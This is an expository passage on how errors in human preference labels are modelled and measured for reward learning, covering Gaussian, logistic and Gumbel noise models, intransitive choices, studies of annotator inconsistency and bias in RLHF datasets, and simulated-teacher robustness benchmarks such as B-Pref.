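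Asking teachers to choose the best of three items provides more information than asking them to compare pairs. Under the extended Bradley–Terry rule, each item's chance of being chosen is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Yellott proved that if choices among three items, and between the pairs within them, follow this rule, the errors must be Gumbel. He explained why the Gumbel distribution is special with a choice of drinks. Someone picks one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, or from a larger table with k identical copies of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of picking coffee should be the same in both cases. Among the models he considered, only those with Gumbel errors guarantee this. With Gaussian errors, extra copies favour the best-liked drink, because the highest of many Gaussian values varies less as their number grows. With Cauchy errors,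 extra copies bring the three drinks closer to equal shares, because very large errors outweigh the differences in reward.

Three-way choices don't always determine the type of the error distribution. Yellott had conjectured that they do, but he later published a counterexample. The counterexample doesn't apply to the Gaussian, whose characteristic function, a kind of frequency decomposition, is never zero. Yellott's 1977 proof covers every such distribution.

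The noise models have been harder to tell apart with real data than in theory. Yellott describes a large set of paired comparisons that Dawkins published in 1969. The Gaussian, logistic and Laplace models all fit them very well, because their predictions for pairs were nearly identical.

### Choices that form a cycle

All the models so far predict that if A beats B more than half the time and B beats C more than half the time, then A beats C more than half the time. Psychologists call this weak stochastic transitivity. Whatever the shape of the link, it holds whenever each item has one value and the errors are independent and identically distributed, because the higher-valued item in any pair then wins more than half the time. Thurstone's more general Gaussian cases imply it too.

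In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) designed five gambles to produce violations of transitivity, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number and the chance as a sector of a disc, so small differences in the chance were easy to overlook. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent in the series, and the better chance of winning when they were far apart.

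He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices leaned this way. Each then chose 20 times between every pair of gambles over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly at the 5% level. Going from the largest prize to the smallest, the first participant preferred each gamble to the next one 75%, 85%, 80% and 85% of the time. Under Case V, those rates imply that this participant would choose the first gamble over the last more than 99.9% of the time, but he did so only 15% of the time.

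A teacher who judges chatbot answers could behave similarly. Suppose she picks the clearer answer unless the other is noticeably more accurate. Answer A is slightly more accurate than B but less clear, and B is slightly more accurate than C but less clear. She prefers B to A and C to B, but she prefers A to C because the difference in accuracy between those two is large enough to notice. A reward model gives each answer one score, so no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

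The experiment doesn't show how common such cycles are. Tversky selected both the people and the gambles to produce them, and he lists several earlier studies that found no significant violations. In a new group of 36 students, 13 met his screening criterion with the same gambles, but only six did when the chances of winning were further apart.

Later researchers also questioned whether the participants' preferences were intransitive. *Risky decision making* recounts disputes over Tversky's statistics and the objection that he hadn't properly allowed for people whose true preferences change. Suppose someone ranks the options A, B, C on a third of occasions, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest. Every ranking is transitive, but A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. This cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity. *Transitivity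 of preferences*, which reconsiders Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies, likewise argues that such violations don't imply intransitive preferences. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, addressed this objection with specially designed lotteries. They report that a cycle can be the most common pattern of preference even after they consider transitive explanations that involve chance.

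The objection shows that preferences can be transitive even when the labels form cycles. But neither the probit nor the Bradley–Terry model can fit the labels that result when a person or a pool of teachers switches between rankings. Cycles can also arise when the errors for different items have differently shaped distributions. Suppose A, B and C all have a true reward of 5. A's perceived value is 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B's is 1, 6 or 8, and C's is 3, 5 or 7. The errors average zero for every item, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

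### What a test on language-model preferences requires

In their work on RLHF, Zhang and Ying write that the probit and Bradley–Terry models are often the most accurate when the options have similar utilities. This is a general remark about preference models, not a measurement on chatbot answers. The two models are also hardest to tell apart when utilities are similar, as the 60% row of the table shows.

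A direct test needs several answers to the same prompt, with every pair compared repeatedly. One label on each of three pairs is too little, even across a million prompts. With only those labels, a developer would naturally count how often the three form a cycle. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, Cauchy errors produce a cycle in 10.7% of triples. Gaussian errors produce the same share if both rates are 75%. Without repeated labels, the developer doesn't know the rates, so the count can't distinguish heavy tails from smaller gaps in quality between the answers.

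A teacher who sees the same pair twice may remember the first choice, so Tversky mixed in other gambles. Using a different teacher for each repetition avoids this but mixes people with different tastes and noise levels, and Thurstone wrote that his law applies fundamentally to the judgements of a single observer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a proof that pairwise labels from teachers with different preferences can't identify how those preferences are distributed, and that identifying the distribution requires rankings of three or more answers.

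In a workable design, each teacher might therefore judge at least five answers per prompt, including some clearly bad ones, and judge the same pairs again after a delay. Five answers make ten pairs, which is enough to test whether the errors are Gaussian without assuming equal spreads. The developer could then combine the evidence from many prompts and teachers, using separate rewards for each prompt and separate noise levels for each teacher so that differences between teachers aren't mistaken for heavy tails.

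## What errors do human annotators make?

Researchers who study language-model training usually call human teachers annotators. None of the studies below fully tests whether annotators' errors are Gaussian, which would require having annotators compare five or more answers to each prompt and then repeat the comparisons. But several test one part of the assumption, such as whether errors average zero or whether all answers are equally hard to judge.

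### Agreement between annotators

Annotators agree much more on some tasks than on others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) collects figures from earlier work, which put human agreement at 81% on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, and at 66% on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. If two annotators each pick the better answer with probability p, independently of each other, they agree with probability

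p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 81% therefore corresponds to p = 89%, and agreement of 66% to p = 78%. Both values are optimistic, because the formula treats all pairs as equally hard. Annotators who were always right on half the pairs and guessed on the other half would agree 75% of the time. The formula would give p = 85%, but they would pick the better answer only 75% of the time.

Agreement between human annotators varies widely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 model responses, and the average correlation between any two of them was 0.967. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time. They gave opposite verdicts in just 10% of cases, so in most disagreements one person saw a tie and the other didn't. When a dataset doesn't allow ties, annotators who see no difference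 still have to choose, so their labels are close to random.

Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers check 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Agreement was 0.94 on whether a text refused the request, which is easy to see, and 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors, which take more effort to check.

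None of these figures disproves equal spread, because a model with equally spread errors also predicts less agreement when two answers are closer in quality. Repeated ratings of a single answer show the spread directly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examines HelpSteer2-Disagreements, a dataset in which several people rated the same answer. The ratings often form separate, polarised groups, and people disagree much more about some answers than others. The four public datasets that Fang and colleagues used to test their model also differ in how much annotators disagree.

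If only a few people rate each answer, some answers will look polarised by chance. But if the polarisation is real, the pooled errors vary more for some answers than for others, and they don't have the single peak of a Gaussian. The annotators would then be the kind of split group that Thurstone excluded when he extended his law from one judge to many.

### The same annotator on a second look

Two people may disagree because their tastes differ, rather than because one of them made an error. Asking one person the same question twice avoids this problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons between chatbot answers to their own questions, without seeing their earlier choices.

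| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

By the formula above, 68% self-agreement corresponds to a person who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time. Self-agreement doesn't measure whether that favourite is the better answer. Strong preferences were more stable than slight ones, as a Gaussian model would predict, but the difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so it could be chance. The researchers still considered the slight preferences too unreliable and tested their models only on the strong ones.

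Annotators are more consistent on other judgements. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated the same pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeated judgements in PRISM, the feedback dataset that contains the example about the South African president. They found 683 cases in which one annotator had scored two nearly identical exchanges on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. The median annotator gave conflicting scores in 56% of their own cases. These two percentages are compatible only if annotators with many cases were much more consistent than the rest.

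In 44 of the conflicting cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. One annotator scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real opinion but respond because the task requires it. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they notice. For example, an annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

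These shares describe only the conflicting cases. The researchers classified conflicts partly by content, counting one as a non-attitude when the exchange gave people nothing to have a preference about. Their finding that every conflict over generic content was a non-attitude therefore follows largely from this definition.

### Suspect labels in public datasets

Repeated judgements are rare, so researchers also use software to find suspicious labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied one such program, Cleanlab, to five public datasets. Cleanlab compares each label with a trained model's predictions and flags the label as a probable error if the model gave it a low probability.

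| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues describe the flagged samples in the last column only as potentially noisy. A model's prediction can contradict a correct label because the model is weak, the two answers are almost equally good, or the annotator has unusual tastes.

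The format of the labels may also explain part of the gap between datasets. HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, contains 160,800 comparisons in its main part. The table lists exactly twice as many samples, 321,600, which suggests that the check treated each answer separately. In a comparison, "chosen" only means better than the alternative. If both answers are poor and the annotator correctly chooses the better one, a model given only that answer would probably predict "rejected", and Cleanlab might flag a correct label. SHP also records comparisons, while HelpSteer's annotators rated each answer on its own.

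Other methods give lower figures for HH-RLHF. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao et al., 2024) compared the dataset's human labels with the scores of eight leading reward models. All eight contradicted the label in 7.1% of comparisons, and five to seven did so in another 18.7%. In one comparison where all eight contradicted the label, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The annotator preferred an answer that suggested talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs over one that recommended a bed and toys.

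Yeh and colleagues then had three new annotators judge 160 of the comparisons and explain their reasons. Of the labels that all eight models and most of the new annotators contradicted, the researchers judged 64% to be clear human mistakes. Even if that share held for every label that all eight models contradicted, these mistakes would make up only 4.6% of the dataset. The total could be higher, because some labels that at least one model supported may also be wrong.

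*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) provides a third check, using a reward model trained on HH-RLHF and other data. The model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of comparisons. GPT-4-turbo also labelled every dialogue for helpfulness and harmlessness, and in 73% of pairs its labels didn't favour either answer. Many of the disputed labels may therefore concern answers of nearly equal quality, where even a careful annotator's choice would be unpredictable.

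### Errors that lean one way

Counts of suspect labels don't show whether the errors cancel out. To test this, Hosking and colleagues checked whether annotators' errors varied with the style of the answers. They gave language models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously, and in either simple or complex language. One group of annotators rated the overall quality of the answers, another marked errors in them, and a third rated their assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

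The annotators missed factual errors, especially when the answer was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious ones. Style therefore caused a systematic error that reversed which group appeared more accurate.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the standard of comparison was the researchers' own annotations. They had designed the experiment, and they concede that their annotations weren't strictly unbiased. It is also unclear why ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were correlated (0.68). Assertive wording might mislead people, better answers might tend to be more assertive, or both might be true.

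In their earlier experiment on the 900 texts, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and errors that misrepresented the user's request had much less effect. Some annotators may care less about accuracy than the researchers do, but the result also fits the finding that annotators often fail to notice factual errors.

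The researchers also included some answers to the wrong prompt. Annotators marked these as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Their poor impression of the whole answer apparently affected their judgement of its details. Ratings of several qualities can therefore share an error.

Revel and colleagues looked for traces of such biases in the reward model. They used GPT-4-turbo to mark 19 features in each dialogue, and a regression to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the reward. With other features equal, the model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text before training on HH-RLHF and 2.09 points higher afterward. Eloquence raised the reward by 1.40 points before training and 0.81 points afterward.

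These figures are only indirect evidence about annotators, but they give some reason to doubt that people simply reward polished writing. Training on human labels strengthened the intended preference for harmlessness and weakened the bonus for eloquence. Part of the remaining bonus may come from the model's earlier training, and eloquent answers may also be better in ways that the 19 features don't capture. A language model labelled the features, and other language models sometimes labelled them differently.

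Revel and colleagues also used a language model to rewrite 1% of the comparisons in a different tone while trying to preserve the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewriting made the preferred answer sound less positive, the odds that the model would stop scoring it higher rose by 13%. Nobody asked annotators to judge the rewritten answers, so it is unknown whether their preferences would also have changed.

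### Large and lopsided errors

A Gaussian distribution also implies that very large errors are rare. Ghafouri and colleagues provide a rough test of this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts in the dataset have the same meaning but different wording, so an annotator without error would give both prompts in a pair the same rating.

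In 281 such comparisons, the two ratings differed by at most 15 points in 70.8% of cases, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5% and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. If the differences followed a Gaussian distribution centred on zero with 70.8% of its values within 15 points, about 4% would exceed 30 points. A logistic distribution fitted in the same way gives about 6%, and a Cauchy about 15%.

The Cauchy figure is the closest, but heavy tails aren't the only explanation. A mixture of careful and careless annotators would produce a similar pattern, as would wording that consistently made one prompt sound worse than the other. Annotators who consider both prompts extremely harmful may also rate both at 100, which increases the share of small differences. With only three pairs of prompts, a single unusual pair could have a large effect. One annotator, for example, rated two equivalent requests for help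 overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

The ends of the scale also limit how symmetric the errors can be. If an answer deserves 95 out of 100, an annotator can overrate it by at most 5 points but underrate it by as many as 95. Ratings near either end therefore can't have Gaussian errors, even if the errors in the annotator's private impression are Gaussian. Asking annotators to compare answers instead of rating them avoids this problem.

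### Errors that annotators share

If the same feature misleads several annotators, their errors are not independent. The effect of assertive wording is one example. Another comes from a driving experiment in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025). Some participants first watched a simulated self-driving car obey the traffic laws, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

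The researchers recruited 259 people, and their final analysis covered 46 in each group. They counted only answers that participants were extremely confident about. People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

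These participants weren't necessarily making mistakes. If a car is likely to drive badly, teaching it to take the cautious route is sensible. But if a developer shows every annotator the same misleading demonstration, their labels may all shift in the same direction. The experiment was about driving, so it is unknown how large the effect would be for chatbot answers.

PluriHarms also suggests that inconsistent annotators share a tendency to rate prompts as less harmful. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Across annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

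Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise around a common average. The data support this, but they don't show that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who rates almost everything at 100 will be very consistent and have a high average, so the scale's upper limit could account for part of the correlation between consistency and average rating. Inconsistent annotators may also hold more permissive views, in which case removing them would exclude an opinion as well as reduce noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, and they leave open whether removing these annotators would improve a reward model.

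Annotators' state while they work could be another shared source of error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under prolonged stress may prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. In their hypothetical example, 20% of labels come from stressed annotators, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. This raises the overall rate of choosing that answer by 0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points, however many labels the developer collects. If the rate would otherwise have been 50%, a Bradley–Terry model would learn a reward gap of 0.12 in favour of the validating answer.

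Shared working conditions could also make the labels less informative. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent annotators. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

All these inputs are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that stress changes preference labels, and they write that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. One of their five testable predictions is that annotators increasingly favour unconditional validation as they see more distressing content. Testing this would require companies' records of individual annotators.

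### Error or honest disagreement

Some labels that look like errors are honest judgements by people with different values. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an annotation error as a label assigned for an invalid reason, such as misreading the instructions. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce these errors, but they can't and shouldn't remove differences that come from ambiguous questions or personal judgement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the same point.

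By this definition, error seems to cause only a minority of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* reports an earlier finding that annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that pure error accounted for less than a quarter of those cases. If the disputed share were exactly 30%, pure error would account for less than 7.5% of all examples. This count misses mistakes that every annotator made, because it covers only examples on which annotators disagreed.

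The explanations that Yeh and colleagues collected show what the rest can look like. They sorted the causes of unreliable labels into six categories and calculated their shares among comparisons on which the three new annotators didn't agree:

| Source of unreliability | Share |
|---|---|
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 37% |
| Different criteria | 29% |
| A highly subjective question | 28% |
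| Misinformation or irrelevance in both answers | 4% |
| Clear mistakes | 2% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 0% |

In a typical subjective question, a user asks for travel advice, and whether shopping or a zoo is the better suggestion depends on the user. The choice can also depend on which criteria matter more, such as when one answer responds directly and the other first asks for more information. Harmful suggestions were more common in comparisons where most annotators considered both answers bad, and accounted for 39% of those cases. People who have to choose between two equally harmful answers may label them nearly at random, even though they agree completely about quality.

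Labels alone often can't distinguish error from disagreement. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. At least three situations could produce this result:

- Everyone slightly prefers A and wavers, choosing it 60% of the time.
- 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, because they value different things.
- Everyone would prefer B if they knew the facts, but A's confident tone always misleads 60% of them.

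In every case, two randomly chosen annotators agree 52% of the time. Asking the same people again would reveal the first situation, because each person would then agree with their own earlier choice only 52% of the time, compared with 100% in the other two. More generally, for a single pair of answers,

self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 × variance of p,

where p is now each person's own probability of choosing A and the variance is taken across people. This assumes that a person's two choices are independent apart from p, so annotators must not simply remember what they chose before.

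Asking annotators the same question again doesn't separate the second situation from the third, since a person who is always misled is as consistent as one with firm values. It also doesn't reveal differences in what people think the question means. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical, and all three can be consistent. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs something besides the labels, such as the annotators' reasons, a check of the facts or interviews about how they understood the instructions.

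*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats logically inconsistent labels as errors and uses "disagreement" only for differences that leave the underlying preference intact. This rule is easy to apply, but it barely accounts for cases where two people have good reasons to prefer opposite answers.

### Which claims fail

The evidence is strongest against the assumption that errors average zero, because assertive wording makes annotators overlook factual errors. Errors also don't seem to have equal spread across groups of annotators, since some answers divide people far more than others and some people are much less consistent. Errors are not independent whenever many annotators are drawn to the same misleading feature, though no one has measured how correlated their errors typically are.

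The evidence on whether errors have thin tails is weaker. Large discrepancies were much more common in PluriHarms than they would be under a single Gaussian, but that result rests on three pairs of prompts and has several possible explanations. Errors can't be symmetric for ratings near the end of a scale, and symmetry elsewhere is largely untested. None of these studies asked the same person to judge the same chatbot answers often enough to test whether that person's private impressions follow a bell curve.

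## How is a reward model's robustness to teacher error tested?

Researchers can't observe a person's true reward, so they usually test robustness with a simulated teacher whose true reward they have chosen. They can then add a known kind of error to the teacher's feedback and measure how much worse the reward model gets.

### The basic experiment

The usual experiment has five steps:

1. Choose a gold reward, which the experiment treats as the truth. For a simulated robot, this is often the reward function that comes with the task.
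2. Program a scripted teacher to compare pairs of items and prefer the one with the higher gold reward.
3. Corrupt some of the labels according to a fixed rule.
4. Train a reward model on the corrupted labels without giving it access to the gold reward.
5. Use the gold reward to compare the result with that of a model trained on the original labels.

The simplest rule for the third step is to reverse a fixed share of the labels. Christiano and colleagues reversed 10% in an influential 2017 paper, according to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025). People can also make other kinds of errors, so later researchers have programmed simulated teachers with more varied errors.

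### The B-Pref teachers

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with five kinds of imperfect teacher. Each teacher compares two short clips of a simulated robot. In the table, the gap is the difference between the clips' total gold rewards, and H is the number of steps in a clip.

| Teacher | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Prefers the first clip with probability σ(β × gap) | β = 1 |
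| Short-sighted | Multiplies the reward at step t by γ^(H−t), then prefers the higher total | γ = 0.9 |
| Mistaken | Reverses the correct label with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Skipping | Gives no label if both totals are below a threshold | Threshold above 0 |
| Indifferent | Declares a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold | Threshold above 0 |

None of the five teachers makes Gaussian errors. The stochastic teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model, which the benchmark's reward models also assume. The mistaken teacher produces uniform label noise. The skipping and indifferent teachers sometimes withhold a preference but never give a wrong one.

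The short-sighted teacher makes a systematic error. Suppose a robot in one clip earns 1 point per step for 40 steps and then falls over, while a robot in another lies still for 40 steps and then earns 1 point per step for the last 10. The first clip is worth 40 points and the second 10, but with γ = 0.9 their weighted totals are 3.4 and 6.5, so the teacher prefers the second clip every time.

The indifferent teacher's threshold can grow as the robot improves. *RIME* (2024) gives the formula as

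threshold = (H/T) × average return × 0.1,

where T is the length of a full episode and the average return is the total reward that the current policy typically earns in one. With 50-step clips, 1,000-step episodes and an average return of 600, the teacher declares a tie when two clips differ by less than 3 points.

Lee and colleagues tested two training algorithms on two walking tasks and two tasks for a robot arm. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from the oracle (a teacher that is always right), the skipping teacher and the indifferent teacher, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. On a difficult four-legged walking task, training with ties and skipped pairs worked better than training with perfect labels alone.

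Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, adapted B-Pref's simulated teachers to label single clips as good or bad. For each label, they picked one of the five B-Pref noise types at random. At two noise levels, which altered 16% and 28% of the labels, their method largely kept its lead over the alternatives. Because every dataset mixed all five types, we can't tell from the results which type does the most harm.

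### Gaussian noise in six kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues did use Gaussian noise, and they applied it to more than comparisons. They simulated six kinds of feedback on robot and driving tasks:

- ratings of clips from 1 to 10
- comparisons between clips
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections, which replace a clip with a better one
- descriptions, which score a group of similar situations and actions
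- comparisons between two such groups.

To corrupt a score, they replaced it with a random draw from a Gaussian centred on the original value, with

standard deviation = noise level × (highest reward − lowest reward).

If rewards range from 0 to 200, a noise level of 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 100. For comparisons, the researchers added noise to the rewards of the clips and then relabelled each pair. This is almost exactly Thurstone's model, and it mostly reverses labels on pairs with similar rewards. For demonstrations, they added noise to the recorded states and actions.

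The Gaussian was truncated to produce only values within the original range. This keeps a rating between 1 and 10, but the errors no longer average zero. With a standard deviation of 5, an item that deserves a 9 gets 6.3 on average, and an item that deserves a 2 gets 4.7. The averages stay in the same order, but the gap shrinks from 7 points to about 1.7. At the highest noise level, 3.0, the standard deviation is three times the range, so the new value is almost equally likely to fall anywhere in it.

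On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, two simulated running and walking tasks, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons degraded first and lost the most correlation with the gold reward as noise increased. Models trained on descriptions were more stable. Models trained on demonstrations started with a lower correlation and lost less of it.

This ranking might not carry over to people. Metz and colleagues designed the noise levels to be comparable, but it is hard to say when a perturbed robot movement is as large an error as a perturbed rating. They also warn that their noise may understate human error in comparisons, because people sometimes misclick or misunderstand the task even when one clip is obviously better.

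### Shifted and random labels

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on HelpSteer2, a language-model dataset. Its annotators graded each comparison on a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). The reward model learns thresholds along with the scores, and the most likely grade depends on where the gap between two responses' scores falls among those thresholds. The model assumes logistic noise, though the paper mentions a Gaussian version.

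The researchers corrupted between 25% and 100% of the training labels, either by moving each label one level up or down with equal probability or by replacing it with a random level. They then measured accuracy on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, as the share of pairs in which the model gave the better answer the higher score.

| Labels corrupted | RewardBench, shifted | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, shifted | RM-Bench, random |
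|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 65.5% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 45.2% |

Shifting every label did almost no harm, while randomising every label reduced accuracy to roughly that of guessing. The model trained entirely on shifted labels scored slightly higher on RewardBench than the one trained on the original labels, so differences of a few points probably reflect chance variation between training runs.

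The shifts in Afsharrad and colleagues' experiment go up as often as down, so they average out for most labels. The experiment didn't test errors that always go in the same direction, such as a bias towards long answers. Afsharrad and colleagues still call the shifts systematic and conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases.

The shifts also never reverse a preference: a label of +1 becomes 0 or +2, so the worst outcome is a tie. A random replacement reverses a preference three times in seven, so corrupting 25% of labels at random reverses about 11% of preferences, and corrupting all of them reverses 43%. The two columns for each benchmark differ in how many preferences are wrong as well as in how the errors arise.

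### What the outcome measures detect

Accuracy on clean pairs, meaning pairs with uncorrupted labels, measures how often the model puts two items in the right order. Rank correlation with the gold reward compares the order of a whole list, and equals 1 if the model's order matches the gold order and −1 if it is exactly reversed. Both can be high despite a rare but serious error. Suppose a reward model ranks 100 answers perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. A policy that always gives the top-scoring answer would give the worst one, even though the model orders 98% of pairs correctly and has a rank correlation of 0.94.

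Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test. With no added noise, the model in the table above got 86% of the easy pairs in RM-Bench right, but only 42% of the hard ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the model seems to systematically score the wrong answer higher on hard pairs, which its overall accuracy of 65% doesn't show.

Calibration, unlike either of these measures, shows whether the reward gaps are the right size. If a Bradley–Terry reward model is calibrated, the higher-scoring item should win 88% of the comparisons in which the scored gap is 2. A model that learned the right order but doubled every gap would have perfect accuracy and poor calibration. Good calibration isn't enough either, because a model that gives every item the same score is useless but can still be calibrated. It predicts 50% for every pair, which is correct on average if the items appear in random order.

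Afsharrad and colleagues measured the score gap between the two answers in pairs that a model ranked wrongly. On RewardBench, a standard Bradley–Terry model made 433 errors, with an average gap of 3.8 in favour of the worse answer. Their graded model made 282 errors, with an average gap of 0.5. The average gaps are hard to compare because each model's scores are in its own units. Dividing all of a model's scores by ten would make its gaps ten times smaller without changing any ranking.

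Another test avoided this problem by converting each model's gaps into the seven grades. On held-out data, the graded model predicted the annotator's exact grade 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. Three other models, with thresholds fitted after training, reached at most 16% and 49%. This test still scores predictions against the annotators' grades, so a correct prediction counts as an error if the annotator was wrong.

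The most direct measure is the gold reward of a policy trained on the reward model. Lee and colleagues divide this by the gold reward of a policy trained on the gold reward to get a normalised return. If the first policy earns 450 points and the second 600, the normalised return is 0.75. This measure would reveal the badly misplaced answer in the example above if the policy finds it. The result therefore depends on how hard the policy searches for high scores, and also on how thick the reward's tails are, which a later section discusses.

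A policy can earn a low return even with a good reward model, because the training algorithm might have failed. It can also earn a high return with a flawed reward model, if the errors happen not to matter. Metz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a reward model's correlation with the gold reward and the return of the resulting policy. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the correlation was high but the policies were mediocre, while in one with a humanoid robot, the correlation was lower but the policies were nearly as good as the experts. Moderate noise sometimes even improved the policy, perhaps because it made the reward model rely less on very close pairs. Reporting only the reward model's accuracy, or only the policy's return, could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about robustness.

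### Errors in the benchmark

A benchmark's own labels can be wrong too. If they are wrong in a share e of pairs, and these errors are unrelated to the model's, then

measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − e) + (1 − true accuracy) × e.

With e = 5%, a model whose true accuracy is 90% scores 86%, and a perfect model scores 95%. Such errors bring models' scores closer together but don't change their order on average.

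Errors in a benchmark's labels are worse when the reward model's teachers made the same errors, because the model then scores higher for having learned them. Suppose that in 5% of the pairs the worse answer is more assertive, and its tone misled the benchmark's labellers every time. A perfect reward model would score 95%, while a model that had learned the same mistake from its teachers, and was right about everything else, would score 100%. Hosking and colleagues found that assertive wording hides factual errors, so this is a realistic concern for any benchmark that relies on human judgement without checking the facts.

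The same problem affects the starting point of a noise experiment. Afsharrad and colleagues added noise to labels from real annotators, so their 0% condition, which has no added noise, can still contain errors. If 10% of binary labels are already wrong and a researcher reverses a random 10% of all the labels, about 18% end up wrong, because some of the reversals correct existing mistakes. Scripted teachers avoid this problem because their original labels are correct by definition.

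### Holding the share of wrong labels fixed

Testing whether the kind of error matters requires keeping the amount of error constant, which B-Pref doesn't do. Its mistaken teacher reverses 10% of labels on every kind of pair, while its stochastic teacher is wrong 27% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 0.7% of the time when the gap is 5. Multiplying the gold reward by ten would leave the task unchanged but make the stochastic teacher almost perfect. If one teacher does more damage than the other, the cause could be that it gives more wrong labels.

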